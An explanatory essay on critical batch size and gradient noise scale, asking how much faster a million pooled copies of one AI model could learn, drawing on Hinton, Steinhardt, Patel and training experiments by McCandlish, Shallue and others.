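# Critical batch size and how fast many copies of one AI could learn together

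## Why many copies of one AI might learn faster than one

The critical batch size is roughly the amount of data a neural network can average into a single update before more data stops speeding up its learning by much. Engineers use it to judge how many machines they can usefully put to work on one training run. A company can also run a million identical copies of an advanced AI system at once, and the copies can pool what they learn. How much faster a million copies learn than one depends in large part on the critical batch size.

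### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The calculation uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, which store what the network has learned. Another machine with a copy of the weights can run the same network.

Training means changing the weights so that the guesses get better. The training program gives the network an example and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the guess was bad and small when it was good. It then computes the gradient, which records for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Together these numbers give a direction: the combined change in all the weights that would lower the loss fastest. (Strictly, the gradient points uphill, towards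 more loss, and the program moves the weights the opposite way. In ordinary usage, "following the gradient" means going down.) The program moves the weights some distance in that direction, and one such move is a step, or an update. The learning rate sets the distance:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Training takes more steps than necessary when the learning rate is very small, but a very large learning rate overshoots and can increase the loss, because the gradient gives the slope only at the current weights.

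The gradient from one example is a poor estimate of the right direction to change the model, because a change that helps with a sentence about cricket may hurt with a sentence about tax law. Trainers would like the gradient over all the text the model might be given, but it would take too long to compute at every step, so the program draws a batch of examples and averages their gradients. The number of examples (or tokens, or attempts at a task) in the batch is the batch size.

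*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes what happens when batches are very small or very large. With a very small batch, each step is mostly noise, and the weights move in the right direction only over many steps. With a very large batch, two random batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch size doubles the computation but hardly improves the step.

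### A thousand copies, one change

Suppose that a thousand copies of one model start with the same weights. Each reads a different page and uses it to compute a change to the weights. A program averages the thousand changes and sends the result back, and every copy applies it. The copies are then identical again, and each has benefited a little from all thousand pages after reading only one. Then the next round begins.

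Apart from rounding errors, this is the same as one copy reading all thousand pages and then making one change. Engineers call the method data parallelism, and it is a very common way to train large models because it saves time. McCandlish and colleagues point out that a training run that can't be spread over many machines may take too long to be feasible, however much computing power is available.

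A single copy could also read the thousand pages one after another and change its weights after each. That would take a thousand steps, but each step after the first would build on the changes from earlier pages. The thousand copies working in parallel take only one step, and they all compute their proposed changes from the same starting weights, so no proposal can build on another.

Averaging the results of many copies into one step can still be nearly as good as taking many steps in a row. If each small step is mostly noise, a thousand of them in a row move the model only roughly in the right direction, and one larger, more accurate step gets almost as far. McCandlish and colleagues make this point about small batches. Once the average is already accurate, adding more copies makes the same step only slightly more exact, and the model would improve more by taking another step.

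### Hinton's argument and Steinhardt's numbers

The best-known case for pooled learning is Geoffrey Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). Hinton argues that the same digital model can run on any number of machines and outlast all of them, because its software is separate from the hardware. In a brain, or an analogue computer that imitated one, knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost with it. It can be passed on only if a successor learns to imitate the original's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Thousands of identical digital agents can look at thousands of different datasets and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

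He described the procedure again in a 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy works out how to change its weights, and then all of them adopt "the average of what everybody wants". With a trillion connections, he said, the copies exchange on the order of a trillion bits, and each benefits from the experience of all the others.

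The argument seems right about communication, because people can share what they know only through speech and writing, while identical copies are not limited to these. But much of each trillion-bit message may be the same from copy to copy. If each copy has already seen enough to estimate the gradient well, they will all send nearly the same estimate, and the average will be little better than any one of them. In these statements, Hinton does not say how much experience that takes.

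Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, credits the argument to Hinton and put numbers on it in a 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?* The forecast estimates how fast a hypothetical language model of 2030 could learn, based on how fast each copy takes in experience, how many copies run at once, and how well a model can use that much experience in parallel.

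Steinhardt uses an estimate that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. By this measure, a copy that processes 500 tokens a minute runs "at human speed". GPT-4 was already close in April 2023, at about 370 words a minute.

Steinhardt estimates the number of copies in two ways. The first is based on hardware, since whoever trains a model must have enough of it to run many copies afterwards. The computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could have run that model for about 3,400 years at human speed. Projecting the growth of training runs and datasets to 2030, he estimates 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run took less than 1.2 years, the same hardware could run about 1.5 million copies at once. The second estimate is based on customer demand. He roughly guesses that ChatGPT use in January 2023 amounted to 50,000 person-days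 of text each day, and he found a twentyfold increase fairly plausible, which would also mean about a million copies.

A million copies running at human speed gather a million days of experience every day, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500 human-equivalent years. He guessed 125 years a day for GPT-4. He says a model that learned from its users in this way could observe more about human nature in an hour than a person does in a lifetime.

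He also says that an operator can run fewer copies at higher speed. Spreading one copy over more chips makes it *k*² times faster but cuts total output by a factor of *k*, so a model at five times human speed could run at 125 times human speed with a fifth of the total output. If extra copies stopped helping parallel learning, the operator could run fewer, faster ones and finish each round sooner.

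Steinhardt's forecast covers the third requirement much more briefly than the other two. He argues that extreme parallelism "should not harm learning efficiency much" because batch sizes in the millions are routine and the gradient noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues predicts little loss of efficiency below the critical batch size. The noise scale measures how much the gradients of single examples vary relative to their average.

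The second reason holds only up to a certain batch size. Training speeds up almost in proportion to the batch size until it reaches the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues expect a fairly rapid switch after that, with further parallelism bringing minimal benefit. Steinhardt does not estimate where the switch would come for a model that learns from conversations or from work, or compare it with the amount of experience a million copies would produce between updates. His claim is therefore supported only below the critical batch size.

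The first reason depends on what counts as a unit of experience. A million frames of a video game, a million tokens of text and a million finished conversations are very different amounts of experience. McCandlish and colleagues report batches of more than a million timesteps for an AI that played the game Dota 2, but only thousands or tens of thousands of images for image recognition, and they try to explain why the figures differ so much. A batch size that works for one task is therefore weak evidence about what will work for another.

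### Is a day of experience a day of learning?

One reader raised a different objection in the comments on the forecast, that "human-equivalent years" seemed the wrong unit for this kind of learning. The reader argued that people learn by exploring actively. They seek out what they don't know, look for blind spots, connect separate pieces of knowledge, and follow a subject in depth for years. According to the reader, a language model that learns from feedback on its answers does none of this, because it answers what people happen to ask. People also mostly ask a chatbot for things they expect it to do well, so it gets less feedback where it is weak. The reader granted that so much data might produce a great deal of knowledge, but thought it might leave the model frighteningly capable on some topics and stupid on others.

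The objection is a good one against the unit but weaker against the underlying idea, because developers don't have to train on whatever users type. Copies could practise on tasks chosen for their difficulty, or pick their own. Steinhardt himself warns against thinking of the 2030 model as a "sped-up human", since its mix of strengths and weaknesses would differ from a person's.

Part of the objection holds even if the copies get better experience, though. In 2,500 years of human study, each year builds on the one before. The model's 2,500 years are about a million days that separate copies live through at the same time, and no copy can build on what another has found until an update passes it on. How much this matters depends on how many updates fit into the day and how much experience each can absorb.

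### One AI learning every job

The more recent and stronger versions of the claim come from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. His *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) starts by arguing that current models do not improve with practice as an employee does. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written notes to the next student, who has never played either. No notes would be good enough to teach the instrument this way. But a chatbot's weights do not change as someone uses it, so notes are almost all that a user can leave for the next session.

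Patel expects researchers to solve this eventually with continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its weights while it works. Copies of the model working in different jobs across the economy could then "amalgamate their learnings", so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The phrase "intelligence explosion" usually refers to AI systems that design better AI systems, but Patel's version doesn't require this. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, he says everyone overlooks the collective advantages AIs have from being digital, which have nothing to do with raw IQ. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expects billions of human-like intelligences that can copy themselves and merge all they have learned.

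Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025. Patel suggested that a model whose copies learned every human skill at the same time and then merged the results would be functionally superintelligent, even without improving its own software. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but would not say how rapid, because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. Neither discussed how well the merging would work.

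In the December 2025 essay, Patel guessed that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot on the job, but he questioned whether the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that this holds for consulting but not for AI research or physical work, where even the billionth copy might encounter something new. The critical batch size is a further difficulty because a million copies may each see something new and still gain little from averaging it all into one step.

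In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel described a base model that changes every day based on millions of work sessions. Regulators tend to plan their checks for the period between training and release, and he argued that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense if that period disappears. He also acknowledged that pooling many customers' copies of the weights back into the main model is different from updating one copy, and may be technically harder. He predicted that "in due time that too will be solved", but didn't say how.

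AI models also still lacked continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls this one of the biggest obstacles to truly general models, and reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic than Patel or Sutskever. Amodei is also a lead author on the 2018 paper that Steinhardt relies on.

If pooled experience turns into skill at close to the rate Steinhardt's figure suggests, one company's AI could master a new field in days while courts, regulators and rival firms still learn at human speed. If most of the experience beyond some batch size is wasted, the AI would still see far more than any person, but its progress would depend on how quickly it could take one step after another, and institutions would have more time to respond. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much experience a model can usefully average into a single step, and on what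 makes that amount larger or smaller.

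## Why averaging more gradients stops helping

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which allows a longer step, but a step that is too long overshoots even with an exact gradient. McCandlish and colleagues used this to derive a formula for how much experience is worth averaging into one step.

### Signal and noise in a batch

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model, L for its loss averaged over all the experience it might be trained on, and G for the gradient of that loss. The training program estimates G, the true gradient, by averaging the gradients of a batch of B random examples. Each example's gradient equals G plus an error. The errors point in different directions, so they partly cancel in the average.

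The average of B independent measurements has 1/B of the variance of a single one. A gradient has one component for every weight, so its variance is a table of numbers, the covariance matrix Σ, which shows how much each component varies between examples and how far the components vary together. The batch gradient therefore has mean G and covariance Σ/B.

The variances of all the components add up to tr(Σ), the trace of Σ. This is the average squared length of the error in one example's gradient, and averaging over a batch of B examples reduces it to tr(Σ)/B. The typical length of the error is the square root of that, so a batch a hundred times larger reduces the error only to a tenth.

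### How far one step can go

Near the current weights, a slope and a curvature describe the loss fairly well. If the program moves the weights a distance set by the learning rate ε against some direction V, then

L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ ε² VᵀHV

Here GᵀV measures how closely V agrees with the true gradient. H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slope changes as the weights move, and VᵀHV is the curvature along V. The gain from a step is proportional to ε, but the increase in loss from curvature is proportional to ε², so a long enough step always overshoots.

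The program has only the batch gradient to use as V. Averaged over all the batches it could have picked, the result is

expected loss after the step ≈ L − ε|G|² + ½ ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Noise doesn't change the expected gain, because random errors cancel on average, but it adds a penalty, because random movement in a curved valley tends to carry the weights up the sides. The term tr(HΣ) adds up the noise, counting steeper directions more heavily. The batch size appears in the expression only as the divisor of this term.

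The best learning rate is the one that makes the expected loss as low as possible. A little algebra gives that learning rate and the progress it brings:

best learning rate = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

With a noiseless gradient, the maximum step size ε_max would be |G|²/GᵀHG, and the maximum progress would be ½|G|⁴/GᵀHG. B_noise, the full form of the gradient noise scale, is the increase in loss that curvature causes through the noise in a single example's gradient, divided by the increase it causes through the true gradient.

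Suppose the noise scale is 1,000 examples. A batch of 10 then makes about 1% of the maximum progress per step, a batch of 100 makes 9%, and a batch of 1,000 makes 50%. A batch of 10,000 makes 91%, and a batch of 100,000 makes 99%. The first tenfold increase multiplies progress by about 9, and the last by about 1.09.

Larger batches speed up training because they reduce gradient noise, which lets the program use a higher learning rate. Once the noise is negligible, only the curvature of the loss limits the step size, as Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also note in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) shows the same pattern in a single linear neuron. The largest stable step grows in proportion to the batch size at first, then levels off once the batch exceeds the effective rank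 of the inputs (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary much). The level it reaches is the stability limit of gradient descent with no noise.

The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute at every step, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly use a simpler version. If the loss curves equally in every direction, H cancels out and leaves

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The gradient noise scale is the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) equivalently defines it as the number that, divided by the batch size, gives the squared distance between the batch gradient and the true one, relative to the squared length of the true one. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the error in the batch gradient is as long as the true gradient. At ten times that batch size, the error is about a third as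 long.

### Trading data for steps

If each step at batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the maximum progress, the program needs 1 + B_noise/B such steps to match one noiseless step. Those steps use up B + B_noise examples. McCandlish and colleagues add this up over a whole training run. Let S_min be the number of steps the run needs with unlimited batches, and E_min the number of examples it needs with very small ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Then

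S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

Subtracting 1 from each ratio and multiplying gives the trade-off law:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data.

B_crit and the noise scale are different quantities. McCandlish and colleagues find B_crit by training many models to the same level of performance at different batch sizes and fitting a curve to the results. They estimate the noise scale from the gradients of a single run, and their theory predicts that its average over the run will roughly equal B_crit.

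For example, a run that needs at least 10,000 steps and has a critical batch size of 1 million tokens needs at least 10 billion tokens of data.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps needed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 1,010 billion |

Between the first row and the last, the batch grows a thousandfold and training gets about eleven times faster, if every step takes the same time. The number of extra tokens needed to save a step also rises steeply. Increasing the batch from 0.1 million to 1 million tokens takes about 100,000 extra tokens for each step saved, while increasing it from 10 million to 100 million takes a billion.

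A laboratory that has to buy its computation will stop enlarging its batches somewhere near the critical batch size. A company whose copies are already at work gets much of the experience as a by-product, though it still has to compute the gradients, and it may be willing to waste most of that experience. For that company the middle column matters more, and the figure there never falls below 10,000, however much experience the copies gather.

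Researchers also use "critical batch size" to mean different things. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenGNS* that some set the threshold at a 20% overhead, much stricter than the original 50% loss of efficiency. If overhead means data beyond the minimum, the formula puts this threshold at a fifth of B_crit. Others report the largest batch that still reaches a given loss at all, which can be much larger. Figures from different studies may therefore differ because of the definitions used rather than the models.

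### Other routes to the same curve

A derivation with this many approximations would deserve less trust if it were the only one. Mathematicians who study convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no separate valleys) had reached a similar split earlier. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, quote a bound that Guanghui Lan proved in 2012 for an accelerated form of gradient descent. Apart from constant factors, after T steps with batches of B examples the remaining error is at most

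h/T² + m/√(T·B)

where h limits how sharply the loss curves and m limits how steep it is. The second term shrinks as the batch grows. The first depends only on the number of steps, so with unlimited batches, halving the number of steps quadruples the error that the bound allows. Setting the two terms equal gives a critical batch size that grows with the cube of T, which suggests that longer runs to a lower loss can use much larger batches.

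Shallue and colleagues warn against relying on such results because they are worst-case limits and assume convexity, which neural networks lack. For a class of less smooth convex losses, the standard bound doesn't improve with batch size. The algorithm matters too. *Better Mini-Batch Algorithms via Accelerated Gradient Methods* (Cotter, Shamir and colleagues, 2011) showed that standard gradient methods may sometimes gain little from batching, and proposed an accelerated method to fix this.

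Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of convexity in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*. They took a known bound on how fast gradient descent converges, treated it as exact, and found that the number of steps to a goal is about c₁/B + c₂. This is the same curve as S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B), with S_min = c₂ and B_crit = c₁/c₂. As the goal gets stricter, c₁ grows faster than c₂, so the critical batch size seems to rise here too.

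The same law applies to reinforcement learning of language models, where the unit of experience is a whole response. *Two Clocks* (2026) derives that the number of responses needed per unit of progress is proportional to B + B_noise, provided the learning rate is tuned for each batch size.

### Measuring the noise scale

Data parallelism yields the simple noise scale almost for free, because the program already has each machine's gradient as well as their average. Noise adds length to a gradient. A gradient from B examples has an average squared length of |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so the averaged gradient tends to be shorter than the ones that went into it. McCandlish and colleagues record the squared length before and after averaging, which gives two equations with two unknowns:

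tr(Σ) ≈ (length² before − length² after) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

|G|² ≈ (B_big × length² after − B_small × length² before) / (B_big − B_small)

B_small is the number of examples each machine processes, and B_big is the number in the whole batch. Suppose eight machines process 1,000 examples each, and the gradient's squared length is 11 before averaging across machines and 2.25 after. Then tr(Σ) is 10,000 and |G|² is 1, so the noise scale is 10,000 examples. The current batch of 8,000 is slightly below that, so adding machines would still help a good deal.

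The same test would work for copies that pool their weight changes as Hinton describes. If the average of their proposed changes is much shorter than a typical one, each copy's change is mostly noise, and adding copies will make the next step better. If averaging hardly shortens the changes, they are already similar, and adding copies will help little.

A single estimate of the ratio is unreliable because the formula for its denominator, |G|², subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. McCandlish and colleagues keep separate running averages of the numerator and denominator over many steps before dividing. Naganuma and colleagues get a steadier estimate by treating each machine's gradient as a separate sample.

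The measured noise scale also depends on the learning rate. McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 while training an image classifier and a small language model. The noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. They attribute this to the weights settling near a minimum of the loss when the learning rate is low, where the true gradient is small but the noise is as large as before. Aach and colleagues saw the measured noise scale of a language model vary almost tenfold as they raised the learning rate 8-fold and 16-fold. Well-tuned runs, however, gave nearly the same values even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. So a noise scale from a badly tuned run is close to meaningless, but one from a well-tuned run at a small batch size can show how much larger the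 batch could usefully be.

### What makes the noise scale grow

The simple formula suggests that the noise scale should rise during training. As the loss approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks, while the variation between examples may stay about the same. If |G| halves and tr(Σ) doesn't change, the noise scale quadruples.

OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier, which might first learn to detect edges and textures. Most images contain these, so a few are enough to show what to change. Later, when it is learning about cats and dogs, it can use many more images before they become redundant. In OpenAI's experiments, the noise scale typically grew by a factor of ten or more over a training run.

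A larger noise scale does not make learning faster by itself. The maximum progress per step is ½|G|⁴/GᵀHG. When |G| halves and the curvature stays the same, the model can use four times as much experience at once, but even a step with a perfect gradient makes only a quarter as much progress. OpenAI has some evidence that the growth in noise scale is not just a side effect of slower learning, since more capable models reach a higher noise scale on the same data.

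Harder tasks should also have larger noise scales. McCandlish and colleagues reason that examples of a complex task have less in common, so the model learns less about the rest from each one. In reinforcement learning, they expect the largest values where rewards are rare or come long after the actions that earned them. They expect smaller values for models that generate data than for models that classify it, because an image may give the model more information than a label. OpenAI concludes that future systems will tolerate larger batches because they will be more capable and work on harder problems. This is the best theoretical reason to think that a million copies could use much of their experience.

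Model size should have little effect on the noise scale. Both tr(Σ) and |G|² are sums over all the weights, so doubling the number of weights roughly doubles both, and their ratio stays about the same. Larger models do have larger noise scales, but apparently only because they reach a lower loss. Aach and colleagues found this across language models from 22 million to a billion weights.

McCandlish and colleagues calculate that when the noise scale changes during a run, the batch size should grow with its square root, so that an extra example saves the same amount of time at any point in the run. Their theory predicts that adjusting the batch size this way helps only a little unless the noise scale changes a great deal.

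### When copies share an error

Everything so far assumes that the errors in different examples are independent. That is reasonable for random pages from an enormous collection of text, but less so for a million copies working on the same day, because many of their users may be asking about the same news story or struggling with the same software bug.

Suppose that the errors in any two examples have a correlation ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical, and that each has variance σ². The variance of the average is then the sum of B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, all divided by B²:

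variance of the average = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

The second part shrinks as the batch grows, but the first stays at ρσ², so adding more copies can't push the variance below that. With a correlation of 0.01, averaging a million examples reduces the variance about as much as averaging 100 independent ones.

Much weaker correlations can matter when the noise scale is large. If every component of the gradient has the same correlation ρ, using this variance in the formula for progress limits even an unlimited batch to 1/(1 + ρB_noise) of the maximum. With a noise scale of a million examples, a correlation of one in a million halves the best possible progress per step, though it would be very hard to detect between any two copies. A correlation of one in ten thousand cuts the best possible progress to about 1% of the maximum and raises the minimum number of steps about a hundredfold. Real correlations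 probably affect some components much more than others, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is.

The test before and after averaging wouldn't reveal the problem, because an error that all the machines share survives the averaging and the recipe counts it as part of the true gradient. In the example with a correlation of one in a million, the measured noise scale would be about 500,000 instead of a million. The operator would rightly conclude that extra copies help little, but would think the gradient much more accurate than it is.

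Shared errors cancel over time if the circumstances that cause them change from one round to the next. This takes more training steps, and adding copies to each round doesn't replace them. Operators can also lower the correlation between copies' errors by giving copies different tasks or mixing in older experience. When McCandlish and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games, they first advanced each parallel game by a random number of steps, up to 500, so that the games didn't all start at the same point. Averaging over copies or time can't remove an error that never changes, such as a permanent flaw in how an automatic grader scores answers, because the copies are trained toward it as if it were part of the goal.

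### Where the theory can mislead

McCandlish and colleagues call several of their own assumptions unrealistic. Some of these would make the critical batch size look too small, and others too large.

One assumption is that training uses plain gradient descent. Most large models use methods such as Adam, which divides each weight's change by the typical size of its recent gradients. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies the effect of batch size in a simple bowl-shaped loss with noisy gradients, where the loss after any number of steps can be calculated. That loss combines the starting error, which fades at a rate that doesn't depend on the batch size B, with a noise floor proportional to 1/B.

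Momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, makes the starting error fade faster but raises the floor. Preconditioning, the family of rescaling methods that includes Adam, does the same. A large batch lowers the floor again, so these methods help most when there is plenty of experience to average. The theory for plain gradient descent therefore underestimates the critical batch size when these methods are used. Zhang and colleagues confirmed on real networks that momentum and preconditioning raise it.

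The shape of the curve may change as well. Naganuma and colleagues analyse a method that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, up or down. The noise scale for this method compares the sum of the gradient components' standard deviations with the sum of their sizes, and the effect of the errors in their formula shrinks as 1/√B instead of 1/B. At a hundred times the noise scale, their formula guarantees 81% of the maximum progress, while the original formula predicts 99% for plain gradient descent. The guarantee is only a lower limit, but it means averaging could keep helping over a wider range of batch sizes.

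The simple noise scale also assumes equal curvature in every direction. It is too low if most of the noise lies in steep directions and most of the signal in flat ones, and too high in the opposite case. Aach and colleagues found that it tends to underestimate the critical batch size of models that generate text or images, and to overestimate that of an image classifier. They suggest uneven curvature as a possible reason. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no known factor for converting the simple version to the full one, and that none may exist. Their own measurements on language models differ greatly from the simple version's estimates.

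A poorly chosen learning rate can bias these measurements in either direction. If it is too low throughout, the measured noise scale is too high. If an experimenter raises the batch size without raising the learning rate, the steps hardly get longer, so large batches look useless and the estimated critical batch size is too small. *Two Clocks* shows that unless the learning rate is tuned separately for each batch size, the critical batch size shifts with the learning rate and is no longer a property of the task.

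The theory also covers only the training loss. Some researchers have reported that models trained with large batches do well on their training examples but badly on new ones. Shallue and colleagues trained about 168,000 models and found no evidence that larger batches necessarily cause this.

The most serious gap in the calculation is that it covers only the next step. McCandlish and colleagues describe what happens when every step uses a nearly exact gradient and the length that most reduces the loss. The first few steps reduce the loss a great deal, but then the steps shrink rapidly and training almost stalls. The likely cause is that the steepest directions dominate the gradient, so the weights swing back and forth across a narrow valley and make little progress along it. Ordinary training runs tend to settle into steps about twice as long as the best single step. Noise in the gradient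 may also help by moving the weights out of bad places, in which case the real critical batch size is lower than the theory predicts.

McCandlish and colleagues argue that the formula still predicts the relative speed of training at different batch sizes, because the same difficulties affect every batch size. It is much less useful for predicting the minimum number of steps, because that depends on the whole path from the starting weights to the goal. Researchers have to find that number by training models.

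## Experiments on image and small text models

Between 2017 and 2019 several groups counted the steps directly by training many small networks at different batch sizes. Shallue and colleagues at Google ran the most thorough of these studies, training 168,160 models across 35 workloads, where a workload is a combination of a model, a data set and a training algorithm. The models were image classifiers and small language models, and the data sets ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences.

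For each workload, Shallue and colleagues set a goal, such as 25% error on images the model had not trained on, and counted the steps needed to reach it. At each batch size they usually tried 100 combinations of learning rate and other settings, and used the one that reached the goal in the fewest steps. Earlier studies had often tuned the learning rate at one batch size and adjusted it for the others by a rule of thumb, such as doubling it whenever the batch doubles. They found no such rule that worked for every workload. The best learning rate tended to rise with the batch size, but for some workloads it fell again at large batches.

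### Three regimes

Every workload followed the same pattern. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps. Then each doubling saved less, and finally larger batches saved nothing. Increasing the batch size never increased the number of steps. The trade-off law gives the same curve, with gradual transitions between these stages. At a sixteenth of the critical batch size, doubling the batch cuts the number of steps by 47%, and at sixteen times the critical batch size it cuts them by 3%.

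The savings in training steps stopped being proportional to batch size at 16 examples for one workload and at 8,192 for another. The largest useful batch, beyond which the number of steps no longer fell, ranged from roughly 512 to 65,536 examples. It should be well above the critical batch size, because batches larger than the critical size still save some steps.

The largest useful batch size depended heavily on the model. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a 50-layer classifier called ResNet-50 kept benefiting from larger batches well past the size at which VGG-11, an older design, stopped. On news text, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) could use larger batches than an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time. Narrow Transformers could use larger batches than wide ones, but width made no difference for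 a small classifier of handwritten digits.

The data set mattered less, and its size had no consistent effect. Common Crawl, a collection of web text, has about 850 times as many sentences as the news data set, yet the Transformer benefited slightly less from large batches on it. When models trained on a random half of ImageNet, the number of training steps stopped falling in proportion to batch size at a smaller batch size, but removing half of the categories did not have this effect. These results give little reason to think that more of the same kind of experience would by itself raise the limit on useful batch size.

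### How well the noise scale predicted the limit

McCandlish and colleagues did their experiments at about the same time. For image and text models, they found these critical batch sizes and simple noise scales:

| Task | Critical batch size, early in training | Critical batch size, average | Noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
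| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder on SVHN | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Variational autoencoder on SVHN | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Billion Word (news text), in tokens | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |

An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and a variational autoencoder adds random noise between the two steps. The unit is images in every row except the last.

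The noise scale gave nearly the right order for the tasks over a more than thousandfold range. It was within about a factor of two for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Billion Word, but 4.5 times too high for MNIST, 8 times too high for SVHN and 20 times too low for both autoencoders. McCandlish and colleagues describe the noise scale as accurate to about an order of magnitude, and could not explain the differences between tasks. For SVHN they also estimated the full noise scale by moving the weights different distances along gradients from batches of different sizes and recording how far the loss fell. This gave a better prediction, so uneven curvature probably explains part of the error.

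Aach and colleagues saw the same bias in their 433 newer models, but the error for the image classifier largely disappeared when they used the original definition of the critical batch size. The critical batch size was hundreds of images for their image generators but reached tens of thousands for the classifiers. McCandlish and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction.

The limit rose steeply during training. Its average was 15 times its early value on ImageNet and more than 140 times on Billion Word. On ImageNet the noise scale went from 2,000 to 100,000 images in the main phase of training, then to hundreds of thousands and even millions near the end. Part of that last rise happens because the training schedule cuts the learning rate in stages. Merrill and colleagues later also saw the critical batch size grow while training a language model with a billion weights.

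Of these tasks, Billion Word is the most similar to copies reading text. At Steinhardt's estimate of human speed, 500 tokens a minute, 200 copies would read 100,000 tokens in a minute. But the model was a single-layer LSTM that processed 20 tokens at a time, so the figure is weak evidence about an advanced model.

### Do large batches produce worse models?

The best-known evidence that saving steps with larger batches lowers the quality of the result comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training data, each time until the loss stopped improving. Both versions fitted their training examples almost perfectly, but the large-batch version did worse on new examples in all six cases. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for a classifier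 of handwritten digits and 5.3 points for a classifier of photographs in 100 categories.

Keskar and colleagues blamed the shape of the loss around the final weights. They searched a tiny region around each solution for the highest loss, and the loss rose ten to a hundred times more around the large-batch solutions. They argued that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys and into broad ones, where a small mismatch between training data and new data does less harm. A weakness of this sharpness measure is that multiplying the weights that enter a neuron by some number and dividing the weights that leave it by the same number can make a valley look much narrower without changing the network's answers.

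Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, thought that the large-batch models had simply taken too few steps. For the same number of passes through the data, a model with batches 16 times larger takes a sixteenth of the steps. The three researchers found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a model that takes fewer steps ends up closer to where it began.

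They then raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. They also changed batch normalisation, a common method that rescales a network's internal signals by their average and spread across the batch, so that it always used small groups of examples. Together, these changes reduced a gap of 5 points to 1 or 2. The gap disappeared when they also trained the large-batch models for as many steps as the small-batch ones. Their largest batch was 4,096 images, so they did not test whether this holds for larger batches.

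Shallue and colleagues traced much of the disagreement among earlier studies to tuning and training budgets. Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, which favours whichever size that rate suits better. Training for a fixed number of passes through the data favours small batches, because they take more steps, while training for a fixed number of steps favours large batches, because they use more data. In their own experiments, Shallue and colleagues could make either small or large batches do better by changing the budget. On two simple image data sets, where they trained for up to 25 hours per setting, the differences between batch sizes were small enough to be due to chance.

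They did find one case where large batches needed help. ResNet-50 could not reach their goal on ImageNet with batches above 16,384 images until they added label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give the right answer slightly less than full probability. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to a percentage point at large batch sizes and had no effect at small ones. This suggests that gradient noise does discourage overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely), but other methods can do the same.

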